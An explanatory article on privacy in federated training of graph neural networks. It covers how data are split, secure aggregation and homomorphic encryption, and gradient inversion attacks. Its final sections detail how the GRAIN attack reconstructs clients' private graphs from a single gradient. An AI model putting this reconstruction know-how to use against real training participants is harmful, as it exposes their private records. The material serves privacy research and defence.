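# Privacy in distributed training of graph neural networks: what encryption hides and what it leaves exposed

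## Graph neural networks and how a graph is divided among data holders

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for data made up of things and the links between them, such as customers and their payments to one another, or the atoms and bonds in a molecule. The network computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each thing by repeatedly combining the vectors of the things linked to it, and it bases its predictions on these vectors. GNNs are commonly used for fraud detection, drug discovery and product recommendation.

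The data for such a model often sit with several organisations that cannot or will not pool them. *FedGraph* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites the General Data Protection Regulation in Europe and India's rules for payment companies, which keep private user data from crossing borders. *FedGraphNN* (He, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) adds commercial rivalry: pharmaceutical institutions would benefit from one another's data but cannot risk disclosing their own. Federated learning lets such organisations train one model without pooling their data. Each data holder, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends the result to a server, which combines the results from all clients. The records stay with the clients, but the clients compute every message they send from those records. Training on a graph requires more kinds of message than training on other data, because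 a link can connect one client's records to another's.

### What one layer computes

A graph consists of nodes and the edges that link them. A node usually carries features, which are numbers that describe it, and some nodes carry a label, which is the answer the network should learn to predict. In Cora, a small, standard test dataset, the nodes are 2,708 scientific papers, the edges are citations, the features record which of 1,433 words a paper contains, and the label is one of seven classes. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, trained a network with only 20 labelled papers per class and used it to predict labels for the others. Other networks predict whether two nodes share an edge, or assign one label to a whole graph, such as labelling a molecule "toxic".

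A graph of four bank customers is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose customers a and b have accounts at bank A, and c and d at bank B. Money has passed between every pair except a and d, so the edges are a–b, a–c, b–c, b–d and c–d. The banks record whether each customer has a loan, draws a salary, and has been overdrawn in the past year, with 1 for yes and 0 for no.

- x_a = (1, 0, 1)
- x_b = (0, 1, 1)
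- x_c = (1, 1, 0)
- x_d = (0, 1, 0)

The label could be whether the bank has confirmed fraud on the account.

The network works in layers. In each layer every node collects the current vectors of its neighbours, adds them up and transforms the total. For all nodes at once, one layer is

H' = σ(A H W)

H has one row per node and holds the nodes' current vectors, which in the first layer are their features. A is the adjacency matrix (unrelated to bank A), with a 1 in row i and column j if nodes i and j share an edge and a 0 otherwise. Multiplying by A replaces each node's row with the sum of its neighbours' rows. W is a weight matrix, the same for every node, and training adjusts its entries. σ is a simple non-linear function applied to each number separately, commonly ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The rows of H' are the nodes' embeddings.

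*FedGCN* (Yao, Jin and colleagues, 2022) uses the layer in this plain form. Kipf and Welling's original layer also links each node to itself, so that the sum includes the node's own vector, and scales each edge down according to how many neighbours its two nodes have. Later designs take a mean or a maximum instead of a sum, or learn how much weight to give each neighbour. In all of these designs, known as message passing, a node receives a message from each neighbour, combines the messages in a way that does not depend on their order, and updates its own vector.

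Customer a has the neighbours b and c, so the sum for a is (0, 1, 1) + (1, 1, 0) = (1, 2, 1). This means that one of the two neighbours has a loan, both draw a salary and one has been overdrawn. The same addition gives (2, 2, 1) for b, (1, 2, 2) for c and (1, 2, 1) for d. If the weight matrix W has the two columns (1, 0, −1) and (−1, 0, 2), multiplying c's sum by W gives (−1, 3), and ReLU turns that into the embedding (0, 3).

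After one layer, a's vector contains nothing from d. A second layer brings in d's features, because it adds the first-layer vectors of b and c, which both include them. Leaving out the weights and ReLU, the second sum for a is (2, 2, 1) + (1, 2, 2) = (3, 4, 3). In terms of the original features, this is 2x_a + x_b + x_c + 2x_d, where d counts twice because it arrives through both b and c. After L layers, a node's embedding depends on the features of all nodes within L steps and on the edges that lead to them. Yao and colleagues observe that many social networks measure fewer than ten steps from end to end, so a deep GNN would draw on almost the whole graph. In practice, two or three layers are often enough.

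In each training step, the trainer compares the network's predictions with the known labels and computes a gradient, which specifies how a small change in each weight would alter the error. If the prediction for a depends on the records of b, c and d, so does the gradient.

### Three ways of dividing the data

**Whole graphs.** In the simplest case, each client has its own complete graphs. For example, several laboratories may each hold a collection of molecules and want one model that predicts their properties. A heart-toxicity dataset that He and colleagues prepared for such experiments contains 10,572 graphs of about 29 nodes each. No edge runs from one laboratory's molecules to another's, so each laboratory can compute all its embeddings alone.

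*Privacy-Preserving Graph Machine Learning from Data to Computation* (Fu, Bao and colleagues, 2023) breaks a round of training into four steps. The server sends the current weights to the clients. Each client trains on its own data for a while. It then sends back an update, which can be either its new weights or the change from the old ones, since a server that knows the old weights can work out one from the other. Finally, the server averages the updates and starts the next round. In federated averaging, the most common scheme, the server multiplies each client's update by N_k/N, where N_k is the client's number of training examples and N is the total across clients, and adds the results. As He and colleagues point out, the server needs no information about the structure of anyone's graph to do this. The exchange is the same as in federated training on photographs or text.

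**Parts of one graph.** Fu and colleagues describe banks that want to detect fraud together, each with a graph of its own customers and the transactions between them. Some customers also deal with customers of another bank, and each such link is a cross-client edge. In the example, a–b lies inside bank A and c–d inside bank B, while a–c, b–c and b–d are cross-client edges. Yao and colleagues assume that a client knows which cross-client edges touch its nodes. This is reasonable for payments, since both banks handle the transfer, but where clients do not share the identities of their nodes, a cross-client edge may appear in nobody's records.

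The banks can ignore these edges and train as the laboratories do. Bank A would then use only a–b, and the neighbour sum for a would shrink from (1, 2, 1) to (0, 1, 1). How much information is lost depends on how the customers are divided among the banks. A network that classifies nodes relies on nodes of the same class tending to link to each other. If each class is held mostly by one client, few edges cross between clients and little information is lost, according to Yao and colleagues. Many edges cross when every client has the same mixture of classes.

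To use the cross-client edges, the banks can pass embeddings to each other at every layer. *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (Bourgerie, Girdzijauskas and Fodor, 2026) sets out a general procedure, in which a boundary node is a node with a neighbour at another client. Before each layer, every client sends the server the current vectors of its boundary nodes and requests those of the neighbours it lacks. It then computes the layer. After the last layer, it sends the final embeddings of all its nodes to the server, computes its error, and sends its update as before. All four customers in the example are boundary nodes, so Bank A would send vectors for a and b and request vectors for c and d in every layer of every round. In the first layer, these vectors are the features themselves or a direct encoding of them. Traffic grows with the number of boundary nodes.

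FedGCN, the method of Yao and colleagues, needs a single exchange before training starts. The edges and features stay fixed during training, so the sum of each node's neighbours' features stays fixed too. For each node, every client adds up the features of the neighbours it holds. The server adds these partial sums and returns the total.

| Node | Neighbours | Partial sum from bank A | Partial sum from bank B | Total |
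|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | b, c | x_b = (0, 1, 1) | x_c = (1, 1, 0) | (1, 2, 1) |
| b | a, c, d | x_a = (1, 0, 1) | x_c + x_d = (1, 2, 0) | (2, 2, 1) |
| c | a, b, d | x_a + x_b = (1, 1, 2) | x_d = (0, 1, 0) | (1, 2, 2) |
| d | b, c | x_b = (0, 1, 1) | x_c = (1, 1, 0) | (1, 2, 1) |

With a one-layer network, bank A needs the totals for its own customers a and b. With two layers, it also needs the totals for their neighbours c and d, because the second layer combines what the first layer computed for them. Bank A therefore receives all four rows of the last column. After that, only updates and averaged weights are exchanged. In FedGCN, the clients encrypt both the partial sums and the updates.

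A client can be a single person. He and colleagues include social networks in which each user sees only their own connections and those one or two steps further out, so nearly every edge is a cross-client edge.

**Different data on the same nodes.** The laboratories and the banks have the same kinds of record about different things, which is called a horizontal split. In a vertical split, the parties have different kinds of record about the same things. *A Survey of Trustworthy Graph Learning* (2022) gives the example of a financial platform that has its users' deposits and loans, and an online shop that has the same users' shopping history. The edges can differ as well. *Vertically Federated Graph Neural Network for Privacy-Preserving Node Classification* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) describes three holders of data on the same four nodes. The first has three features of each node, the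 social ties between the nodes, and the labels. The other two each have two further features, and the payments between the nodes.

Before training, the parties must determine which of their records belong to the same person, so they need a common list of node identifiers. In Chen and colleagues' design, each holder then runs message passing over its own edges and sends each node's embedding to the server. The server merges the holders' embeddings of a node, for instance by averaging or concatenating them, and runs further layers on the result. It returns the last hidden layer to the label holder, which computes the predictions and the error. Gradients flow back along the same path so that each party can adjust its part of the network. No party has the complete model, because the data holders keep the weights of the early layers, the server keeps those of the middle layers, and the label holder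 keeps those of the output layer.

Roles vary between designs. In *Label Inference Attacks against Node-level Vertical Federated GNNs* (2023), the server holds the labels. *Privacy-preserving design of graph neural networks with applications to vertical federated learning* (2023) covers only two parties, where one holds the graph and all the features and the other holds the labels.

A single project can mix vertical and horizontal splits. *Data distribution in privacy preserving federated learning* (2024), from the UK government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, describes a British-American prize challenge on financial crime, run on synthetic data. A global payment network had the transactions, and the banks had details of the accounts behind them, such as credit scores. The split was vertical between the network and the banks, and horizontal among the banks, since each had the same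 fields about its own customers.

### What is private, and who may be looking

Chen and colleagues count node features, edges and labels as private data. For customer a, these would be the overdraft, the payment to c and the finding of fraud. An edge can be sensitive even when the features reveal little, for example if c is a debt adviser. Bourgerie and colleagues add membership, the fact that a node or edge was in the training data. If the banks train a model only on customers under investigation, anyone who can establish that a was among them learns that a was under investigation.

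Some private information is about an organisation more than any one person. In *Fed-Listing*, Nakarmi, Son and colleagues (2026) study a client's label mix, the share of its nodes that carries each label. For a hospital, this could be the proportion of scans that show a tumour, and for a retailer, it could show which product lines sell.

Whether a fact is secret also depends on the observer. Both banks know about a–c because they both handled the payment. The server may not know about it, and bank B has no reason to know about a–b. In the two-party design with labels on one side, for example, the concern is that the label holder, who knows all the training nodes by their identifiers, will try to find out which of them share an edge.

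Four kinds of observer come up in this literature. The server receives whatever the clients send and can read it unless they encrypt it. Another client receives from the server the weights in each round it takes part in, and any sums or embeddings it needs for its own nodes. The other two are outsiders who may get access to the finished model. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) separates those who can inspect the weights from those who can only submit inputs and read the outputs.

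Colluding parties pool what each of them sees, and a client that colludes with the server can subtract its own contribution from any total. *Aggregation Service for Federated Learning* (2022) allows for a server that colludes with some of the clients, but excludes the case where only one client is honest, which it considers hardly realistic when clients are many and far apart. With two banks, any collusion between the server and a client creates that case, because if bank B colludes, bank A is the only honest client left.

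Some observers are honest-but-curious, which means they follow the protocol exactly and infer what they can from what they see. Others are malicious and depart from the protocol. According to *The Federation Strikes Back* (2024), a malicious server might change the weights it sends out or the model's architecture, and a malicious client might submit false updates.

Research on the label mix covers both kinds of server. Nakarmi and colleagues assume a server that only records the updates it would receive anyway and compares them with updates from its own training runs on similar data. In *EC-LDA* (2025), the server alters the model's parameters before distributing them so that the gradients it gets back reveal more. *Fed-Listing* notes that such tampering is easier to detect and can spoil the model.

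A privacy guarantee holds only against the kind of observer its designers assumed. Chen and colleagues assume honest-but-curious participants and a server that colludes with nobody, and they suggest that a government authority could act as the server. Bourgerie and colleagues also exclude malicious behaviour from their survey.

The table lists the messages that the three splits give rise to, with the parties that receive them.

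| Message | Where and when it occurs | Sender | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node identifiers | Vertical split, and cross-client edges; before training | Each party | The parties with the same or neighbouring nodes |
| Partial sums of neighbour features | Parts of one graph; once, before training | Each client | Server |
| Total neighbour sums | Parts of one graph; once, before training | Server | The client with the node; with two layers, also the clients with its neighbours |
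| Current weights | Whole graphs and parts of one graph; every round | Server | Every client that takes part |
| Update | Whole graphs and parts of one graph; every round | Each client | Server |
| Embeddings of boundary nodes | Parts of one graph; every layer of every round | The client with the node | Server, then the clients with its neighbours |
| Final node embeddings | Vertical split, and some designs for parts of one graph; every round | Each client | Server |
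| Last hidden layer | Vertical split; every round | Server | Label holder |
| Gradients for the embeddings | Vertical split; every round | Label holder, by way of the server | Data holders |
| Finished model, or its answers | After training | Server or clients | Clients and any outside user |

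## What encrypted aggregation promises and who holds the keys

The server needs only the totals of two of these messages, the partial sums and the updates. Encrypted aggregation computes those totals without revealing any single client's contribution. In secure aggregation, clients add random masks to their numbers, and the masks cancel in the total. In additive homomorphic encryption, clients encrypt their numbers, and the server adds the ciphertexts without decrypting them. The two methods differ in who reads the total and in which participants would have to collude to read a single client's contribution.

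### Masks that cancel

Suppose three clients have the numbers 4, 7 and 1. Each pair agrees on a random mask that the server does not know: clients 1 and 2 get 5, clients 1 and 3 get 2, and clients 2 and 3 get 6. In each pair, the client listed first adds the mask to its number and the other subtracts it.

| Client | Number | Masks | Sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | +5, +2 | 11 |
| 2 | 7 | −5, +6 | 8 |
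| 3 | 1 | −2, −6 | −7 |
| Total | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The server receives 11, 8 and −7, which add up to 12, just as 4, 7 and 1 do. An update may have millions of entries, and the clients mask each entry separately.

Masks as small as these would still reveal something about the numbers they hide. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) avoids this by letting numbers wrap around at a fixed limit, as hours do on a clock. With a limit of 100, −7 becomes 93. If each mask is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99, so is each masked number, whatever the client's real number is. The protocol was designed for mobile phones, where sending long lists of masks would use a lot of bandwidth. Each pair of clients therefore agrees only on a short secret seed, and both compute the same masks from it.

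Phones also lose their connection. If client 2 drops out after the masks are in place, the server has only the masked values 11 and −7. These add up to 4 instead of 5, the sum of the two remaining clients' original values, because the masks that client 2 shared with them no longer cancel. Every client therefore splits the key behind its seeds into shares in advance and gives one to each of the others. Any t shares can reconstruct the key, but fewer reveal nothing about it. The server can collect t shares of client 2's key, recompute the missing masks and correct the total to 5.

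This repair creates a new risk if client 2 was only slow and its 8 arrives after the server has reconstructed the masks. The server could then compute 8 + 5 − 6 = 7, which is client 2's number. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore have each client add a second mask of its own and split that mask's seed into shares too. For each client, the server can request shares of the pairwise key if the client dropped out, or shares of the second mask's seed if its number arrived, and honest clients never hand over both for the same client.

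The value of t must be higher than the number of clients that might collude with the server, since t colluders could reconstruct everyone's keys. But the server also needs t clients to respond, so fewer can drop out when t is high. In the scheme from *Fundamental Limits of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts in Federated Learning* (2026), the server can remove the masks of N clients, T of whom may collude, if no more than N − T − 1 are missing at that stage. With ten clients, six can be missing if three may collude, but only one can be missing if eight may collude.

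A malicious server could collect both kinds of share by telling some clients that client 2 had dropped out and others that it had not. Bonawitz and colleagues add a round in which the clients sign the list of survivors, and set t above two thirds of the number of clients, to prevent this. For ten clients this makes t = 7, which allows three colluders and three dropouts. For three clients, the same rule allows no colluders.

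### Adding numbers under encryption

An additively homomorphic scheme has a public key for encrypting, a secret key for decrypting, and a rule for adding ciphertexts. The three clients encrypt 4, 7 and 1 with the public key. The server adds the three ciphertexts, and whoever has the secret key can decrypt the result to get 12.

A miniature version of the schemes in current use shows why this works. The secret key is a number s, and a ciphertext is a pair of numbers (c₀, c₁) such that

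c₀ + c₁ · s = 10 · m + e

where m is the client's number, e is a small random error, and all arithmetic wraps around at 1,000. The client chooses a random c₁ and a c₀ that fits. (In the full schemes, the public key allows it to do this without knowing s.) The key holder computes the left-hand side, rounds it to the nearest multiple of 10 and divides by 10. With s = 7, the ciphertexts could look like this:

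| Client | m | e | c₀ | c₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 857 | 312 |
| 2 | 7 | −1 | 939 | 590 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 97 | 845 |
| Sum | 12 | 2 | 893 | 747 |

Decrypting the sum gives 893 + 747 · 7 = 6,122, which wraps around to 122 and rounds to 120, so the total is 12. The errors also add up, but they stay small enough for rounding to remove. They protect the key, because without them anyone who knew one client's number could solve the equation for s.

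*A Critical Look into Threshold Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (Morona-Mínguez, Pedrouzo-Ulloa and Pérez-González, 2026) describes two full-size schemes of this kind, BFV and CKKS. Both replace the single numbers with polynomials with thousands of coefficients, so one ciphertext holds thousands of values. BFV rounds the error away and gives exact totals, while CKKS leaves it in and gives approximate ones.

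### Who can decrypt

Unlike masking, homomorphic encryption does not require the server to read the total. In FedGCN, Yao and colleagues have all clients share one key pair. The server adds the clients' encrypted contributions without reading them or their total, then returns the encrypted total, which every client can decrypt. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *DHSA*, consider hiding the total important for banks and hospitals, which may not want an outside server to have the model they paid to train.

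But a shared key decrypts every client's ciphertext, not only the total. The server has all the ciphertexts, so if one client gives it the key, the two of them can read every contribution. Jin, Yao and colleagues (2023) acknowledge this weakness in the default set-up of *FedML-HE*. Among ten clients, masks with t = 7 withstand three colluders, while a shared key withstands none. *SenseCrypt* (2025) points out that a client could also act without the server's help, by intercepting another client's update on its way to the server and decrypting it.

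*Towards Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning using Hybrid Homomorphic Encryption* (2026) deals with interception by giving each client its own key to encrypt its update. The client sends this key to the server in a form that other clients cannot use. The design still assumes that no client colludes with the server.

*SenseCrypt* instead keeps the secret key from the clients by giving it to a separate decryption server, which decrypts the totals and sends them the new model. Privacy then depends on the two servers not colluding. Liu and colleagues object that organisations rarely have a third party they all trust, and that adding one creates another possible source of leaks.

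With threshold keys, no single party needs to hold the secret key. Each client has a share of it, and decryption requires a minimum number of shares. In the miniature scheme, the clients could split s = 7 into shares of 2, 4 and 1. To decrypt the sum (893, 747), each client multiplies 747 by its share, which gives 494, 988 and 747 after wrapping around. Adding these partial decryptions to 893 gives 3,122, which wraps around to 122, and nobody has to reassemble the key to get this result. If clients 1 and 2 collude with the server, they still cannot decrypt client 3's ciphertext, because client 3 uses its share only to help decrypt totals.

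Who generates the key shares also matters. In some early schemes, according to the survey *Computing Blindfolded on Data Homomorphically Encrypted under Multiple Keys* (2020), a trusted dealer generated the key and handed out the shares, so the dealer could have read everything. In the protocol that Morona-Mínguez and colleagues describe, each client generates its own share, and the clients combine their contributions into a public key. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026) offers one version with a single key holder and another in which every site must help to decrypt, and switching between them takes only a small code change. If every share is necessary, one absent client can block decryption. Requiring fewer shares allows for absences but makes collusion easier.

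Partial decryptions can leak the key. Anyone who sees 747 and client 1's answer of 494 can work out that client 1's key share is 2, so each client must add noise to its answer. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues report that a little noise is not enough, because a decrypted total can carry traces of the error e, and an attacker who recovers e can solve for s. Researchers have used this attack to recover keys from several widely used encryption libraries. The recommended defence is noise about 2⁶⁴ times as large as the error it must hide, which requires larger ciphertexts. *MOSAIC-FL, a micro-service based privacy-preserving framework with application to genomics* (2026) also replaces all key shares in every round, because an attacker could otherwise combine partial decryptions from different groups of clients.

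| Arrangement | Who reads the total | Who can uncover one client's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise masks | Server | Server with t clients |
| One key shared by all clients | Every client | Server with any one client |
| Separate decryption server | Decryption server | The two servers together |
| Threshold key, T of N shares | Clients, once T of them cooperate | Server with T clients |
| Threshold key, all N shares | Clients, once all of them cooperate | All the other clients, by subtraction |

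No arrangement can prevent the subtraction in the last row, so Liu and colleagues aim to protect against a server that colludes with up to N − 2 clients, which they regard as the highest level of protection possible.

### What encryption costs

Ciphertexts are much larger than the numbers they contain. In one setting that Morona-Mínguez and colleagues tested, each value took up two 240-bit numbers and had 45 bits of precision. With 16 clients and threshold keys, encrypting, adding and jointly decrypting updates with 1.6 million entries took only 3.9 seconds.

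Yao and colleagues use one encryption scheme for FedGCN's neighbour features and another for its updates. Encryption increased the size of one million integers from 8 MB to 119 MB under the feature scheme, and of one million model weights from 8 MB to 70 MB under the update scheme. In their main text, they put the increase for features at about 20 times. For features that are either 0 or 1, such as whether a word appears in a Cora paper, they use Boolean Packing, which packs many values into one integer before encryption. This reduces traffic to about twice that of unencrypted data.

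The doubling applies only to large arrays. One billion packed values grew from 1 GB to 2 GB, but one thousand grew from 1 kB to 398 kB, because a ciphertext is the same size however little it contains. Neighbour sums can also exceed 1, as they do for customer b in the bank example, so each packed value would need extra room.

The FedGraph library encrypts both the features and the updates. Yao and colleagues trained a two-layer FedGCN for 100 rounds on three citation datasets, with and without encryption.

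| Dataset | Traffic, unencrypted | Traffic, encrypted | Time, unencrypted | Time, encrypted | Accuracy, unencrypted | Accuracy, encrypted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 59.21 MB | 3,279.15 MB | 13.29 s | 56.05 s | 0.783 | 0.779 |
| Citeseer | 187.99 MB | 5,791.42 MB | 20.39 s | 113.08 s | 0.658 | 0.660 |
| PubMed | 150.43 MB | 3,612.60 MB | 25.78 s | 93.18 s | 0.774 | 0.757 |

Encryption increased traffic 55-fold for Cora, 31-fold for Citeseer and 24-fold for PubMed. The Cora run used larger encryption parameters than the other two. With those parameters, Citeseer needed 8,084.50 MB, or 43 times its unencrypted traffic. The differences in accuracy are smaller than the variation the library's developers report for each result.

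In a separate comparison on Cora, they measured only the exchange of features before training. Encryption increased this traffic from 56.61 MB to 1,208.87 MB, a factor of 21, and lengthened the whole run from 12.08 to 40.91 seconds. To reduce the traffic, the library can compress the features before encrypting them. Each client multiplies its features by the same random matrix, which can shrink Cora's 1,433 features per paper to 100 numbers. The server can still add the results, because the sum of the compressed features equals the compressed sum. Accuracy remained stable, but the method does not reduce traffic during training.

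Masks add much less traffic. For about a thousand clients and a million 16-bit entries, Bonawitz and colleagues calculate that each client sends and receives 1.73 times as much data as it would without protection. Dropouts require much more computation from the server because it has to recompute the masks that each missing client shared with every remaining one. With 500 clients and 100,000 entries, the server needed 2 seconds when everyone stayed and 62 seconds when a tenth of the clients dropped out.

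DHSA combines masking with homomorphic encryption. Clients mask their updates and use homomorphic encryption only to add up the short seeds that generate the masks. The masks from two seeds add up almost exactly to the mask from the sum of the seeds, so the clients can remove the combined mask once they know the total of the seeds. Only the clients can read the result. Liu and colleagues measured about 1.5 times as much traffic as without protection.

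FedML-HE encrypts only the weights that appear most revealing, so the server can read all the others. Jin and colleagues report that this cut the overhead of encryption by a factor of about 10 for the image network ResNet-50 and up to 40 for the language model BERT.

### What the guarantee covers

To prove that a protocol is secure, cryptographers show that someone who knows only the output could have made up the messages. In the masking example, anyone who knows the total of 12 can pick two random numbers from 0 to 99 and then choose a third so that all three add up to 12 after wrapping around. A list made this way is statistically indistinguishable from the one the server receives, so the server learns nothing from the masked numbers that it could not learn from the total.

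Morona-Mínguez and colleagues call this property input privacy. They define it as requiring that an observer controlling some of the clients learn nothing about the other clients' inputs beyond what can be inferred from the output and the inputs it controls.

The guarantee does not limit what can be inferred from the output. Suppose three banks use a perfect protocol to count how many of them have closed a certain customer's account for fraud. Each enters 1 for yes and 0 for no. If the total is 3, every bank knows the other two answers. If it is 1, the bank that entered the 1 knows that the others entered 0. With only two banks, each can always find the other's answer by subtracting its own from the total.

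Output privacy concerns how much can be learned from the result itself. Improving it requires either changing the result, for instance by adding noise, or giving it to fewer people. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues state that exact homomorphic encryption adds no protection against inference from the decrypted model. In federated training, the clients also receive a new output in every round.

Some information may remain outside the encrypted calculation. When clients mask their updates, the server still knows which clients took part and which dropped out. In FedML-HE, the server can by default read the factor by which it multiplies each client's update. In federated averaging, this factor is the client's share of the training examples.

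### The usual argument for safety

The case for calling encrypted training private usually runs as follows:

1. The raw data stay with the clients.
2. Other participants see only ciphertexts or totals.
3. A total reveals little about any one contributor.
4. Therefore the data are private.

The raw data stay with the clients by design, but this offers little protection by itself. If an observer can reconstruct a customer's features from an update, it hardly matters that the original record never left the bank. The protection that encryption adds therefore depends on how much a single client's update would reveal without it.

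Cryptography can ensure that others see only ciphertexts or totals, provided the key holders do not collude and the recipient needs only the sum of the messages. When banks exchange the embeddings of boundary nodes, a client needs its neighbours' individual vectors. In the vertical design of Chen and colleagues, the server runs further network layers on the embeddings. Encrypted addition alone is not enough for either task, so this guarantee has to be checked for each kind of message.

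The claim that a total reveals little is an assumption about the data, and no proof about encryption supports it. Liu and colleagues write that combining updates covers up each party's information and leaves a "relatively low risk". Yao and colleagues likewise say that summing neighbours' features protects the individual neighbours, except when a node has only one neighbour at other clients. Whether the assumption holds depends on how many contributions go into a total and what the recipient already knows. A sum of updates may combine contributions from millions of phones or only two banks, and a neighbour sum has only as many terms as the node has neighbours. Even if a total hides which bank a pattern came from, it may still reveal that a particular customer was in the training data. Updates and neighbour sums therefore need separate tests in which someone tries to extract private data from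 the actual totals.

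## What one client's gradient reveals about its graph

Without encryption, the server can read each client's update, which in the simplest form of federated training is a single gradient. The server also has the weights the client used. Gradient inversion reconstructs the training data from the gradient and these weights. Researchers first did this with photographs and text. Graphs are harder because the attacker knows neither the links nor the features, and the gradient depends on both.

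### Dividing one gradient by another

Suppose a laboratory trains a network to predict whether a molecule is toxic. After the last GNN layer, the network adds up the embeddings of all the atoms (pooling), which gives one embedding for the whole molecule. A linear layer turns this graph embedding into a score for "toxic":

score = w₁ · h₁ + w₂ · h₂ + b

Let the graph embedding (h₁, h₂) be (2, 1), and suppose the network gives a harmless molecule a 30% chance of being toxic. With the usual error measure for classification, the error then grows at a rate of 0.3 as the score rises. Raising b raises the score by the same amount, so the gradient for b is 0.3. Raising w₁ has twice that effect, because h₁ is 2, and raising w₂ has the same effect as raising b. The client therefore sends (0.6, 0.3) for the weights and 0.3 for the bias, and the server can divide:

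(0.6, 0.3) / 0.3 = (2, 1)

The result is the graph embedding. The server does not need to know the prediction or the error.

It can also read off the label. *Gradient Inversion Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (Sinha, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the error gradient is negative for the correct class's score and positive for every other class's score. In the example, it is 0.3 for "toxic" and −0.3 for "harmless".

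The division works only if the client computed the gradient on a single graph. Suppose the laboratory adds a second molecule, with the embedding (0, 3). It is toxic, and the network gives it a 90% chance of being toxic. The error is −0.1, so the molecule's gradients are (0, −0.3) and −0.1. Adding the harmless molecule's gradients gives (0.6, 0) and 0.2. Dividing the first by the second gives (3, 0), which is neither molecule's embedding.

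Sinha and colleagues apply the same division to the GNN layer. If bank A trains a one-layer network on the label of customer a alone, the division returns a's neighbour sum, (1, 2, 1). GraphSAGE, a common GNN design, has a separate weight matrix for a node's own features. Dividing that matrix's gradient by the bias gradient returns a's own features, x_a = (1, 0, 1), including the loan and the overdraft. In a deeper network, the first layer also computes vectors for a's neighbours, so its gradient mixes contributions from all of these nodes.

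A graph embedding alone does not identify the graph, since many combinations of atoms and bonds could add up to (2, 1). The attacks on whole graphs differ in how they recover the graph from its embedding.

### Testing guesses against the gradient

*GRAIN* (Drencheva, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs a client's graph by guessing small pieces, discarding those that do not fit the gradient, and assembling the rest. The attack assumes an honest-but-curious server that sees one client's gradient from a single training step and knows what each feature means and which values it can take. Drencheva and colleagues consider this knowledge realistic because the server must ensure that all clients encode their data the same way. The features must be discrete, such as atom type, so that the attacker can list the possibilities.

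The test for these guesses is called the span check. Every GNN layer multiplies the vectors of its nodes by a weight matrix, Y = XW, where X has one row per node. If L is the error, the gradient for W is

∂L/∂W = Xᵀ · ∂L/∂Y

Each column of this gradient is a weighted sum of the node vectors. If bank A trains on its own link a–b, with x_a = (1, 0, 1) and x_b = (0, 1, 1), two of the columns could be:

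- 0.2 · x_a − 0.1 · x_b = (0.2, −0.1, 0.1)
- 0.1 · x_a + 0.3 · x_b = (0.1, 0.3, 0.4)

The server sees only the results on the right. In both, the third number is the sum of the other two, as it is in every combination of x_a and x_b. Three yes-or-no features allow eight possible customers. Two of these, (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), fit the pattern, and five, including (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0), do not. The eighth, the all-zero vector, fits whatever the data are, but it cannot occur in the molecules that Drencheva and colleagues tested, whose features are each encoded as a single 1 among several 0s.

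The span check works only if there are fewer nodes than numbers in each node's vector. If bank A also trained on customer c, the columns would combine three independent vectors. Combinations of these can produce any list of three numbers, so every candidate would pass. In a layer whose vectors have 300 numbers, the vectors of 25 nodes span at most 25 of the 300 dimensions, so a wrong guess is very unlikely to lie in their span.

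Even discrete features usually allow too many combinations to test. For molecules, Drencheva and colleagues use eight features, including atom type, electric charge and number of bonds. The attacker builds candidate vectors one feature at a time, tests each incomplete vector against the matching rows of the gradient, and extends only those that pass.

Next, the attacker looks for each node's neighbours. It knows how many to look for, because GNNs often use the number of neighbours as a feature. Suppose a has two neighbours and the candidates are b, c and d. The three possible pairs have feature sums (1, 2, 1), (0, 2, 1) and (1, 2, 0). The attacker has the weights, so it can compute a's first-layer embedding for each pair. That embedding would be an input to the second layer, so the attacker can run another span check, this time with the second layer's gradient. The embedding from a wrong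 pair normally fails this check.

The attacker then attaches neighbours to the outer nodes of the surviving pieces and repeats the check at the next layer. With a two-layer network, each piece eventually covers everything within two steps of its centre, and the final check uses the first linear layer after the GNN.

The attacker assembles the whole graph by depth-first search, starting with one piece, picking a node that still lacks neighbours, and attaching another piece whose nodes match. If two nodes have the same features, the attacker also tries treating them as one node, which allows for rings. Once no node lacks neighbours, the attacker computes the finished graph's gradient for each possible label and compares it with the client's. If none matches, the attacker goes back to the last choice and tries another piece. An exact match is strong evidence that the reconstruction is correct.

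### How often GRAIN recovers the exact graph

Drencheva and colleagues tested two designs, the graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling and the graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour. Each model had two layers with embeddings of 300 numbers. They used molecules from the Tox21 dataset, as well as subgraphs of up to 40 nodes cut from the citation network CiteSeer and the social network Pokec. Each client held one subgraph, and the models were trained to predict the most common class in it.

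For comparison, they adapted two older attacks. DLG, designed for images, starts from random data and adjusts it until its gradient resembles the client's. TabLeak does something similar for tabular data. Both attacks received the correct number of nodes and, in some runs, all the links. The table gives the share of graphs that each attack reconstructed without error.

| Dataset | GRAIN on GCN | GRAIN on GAT | Older attacks |
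|---|---|---|---|
| Tox21 | 68% | 75% | 1–2% |
| CiteSeer | 20% | 61% | 0% |
| Pokec | 15% | 79% | 0% |

The attack needs little equipment. Reconstructing 100 CiteSeer subgraphs from a GCN took 2.5 hours on one graphics card.

Many of the failed reconstructions still resemble the original molecules. Three experts in chemistry and graph theory compared 120 reconstructed molecules with the originals and scored the similarity from 0 to 10. GRAIN's reconstructions averaged 7.1 and DLG's 0.7.

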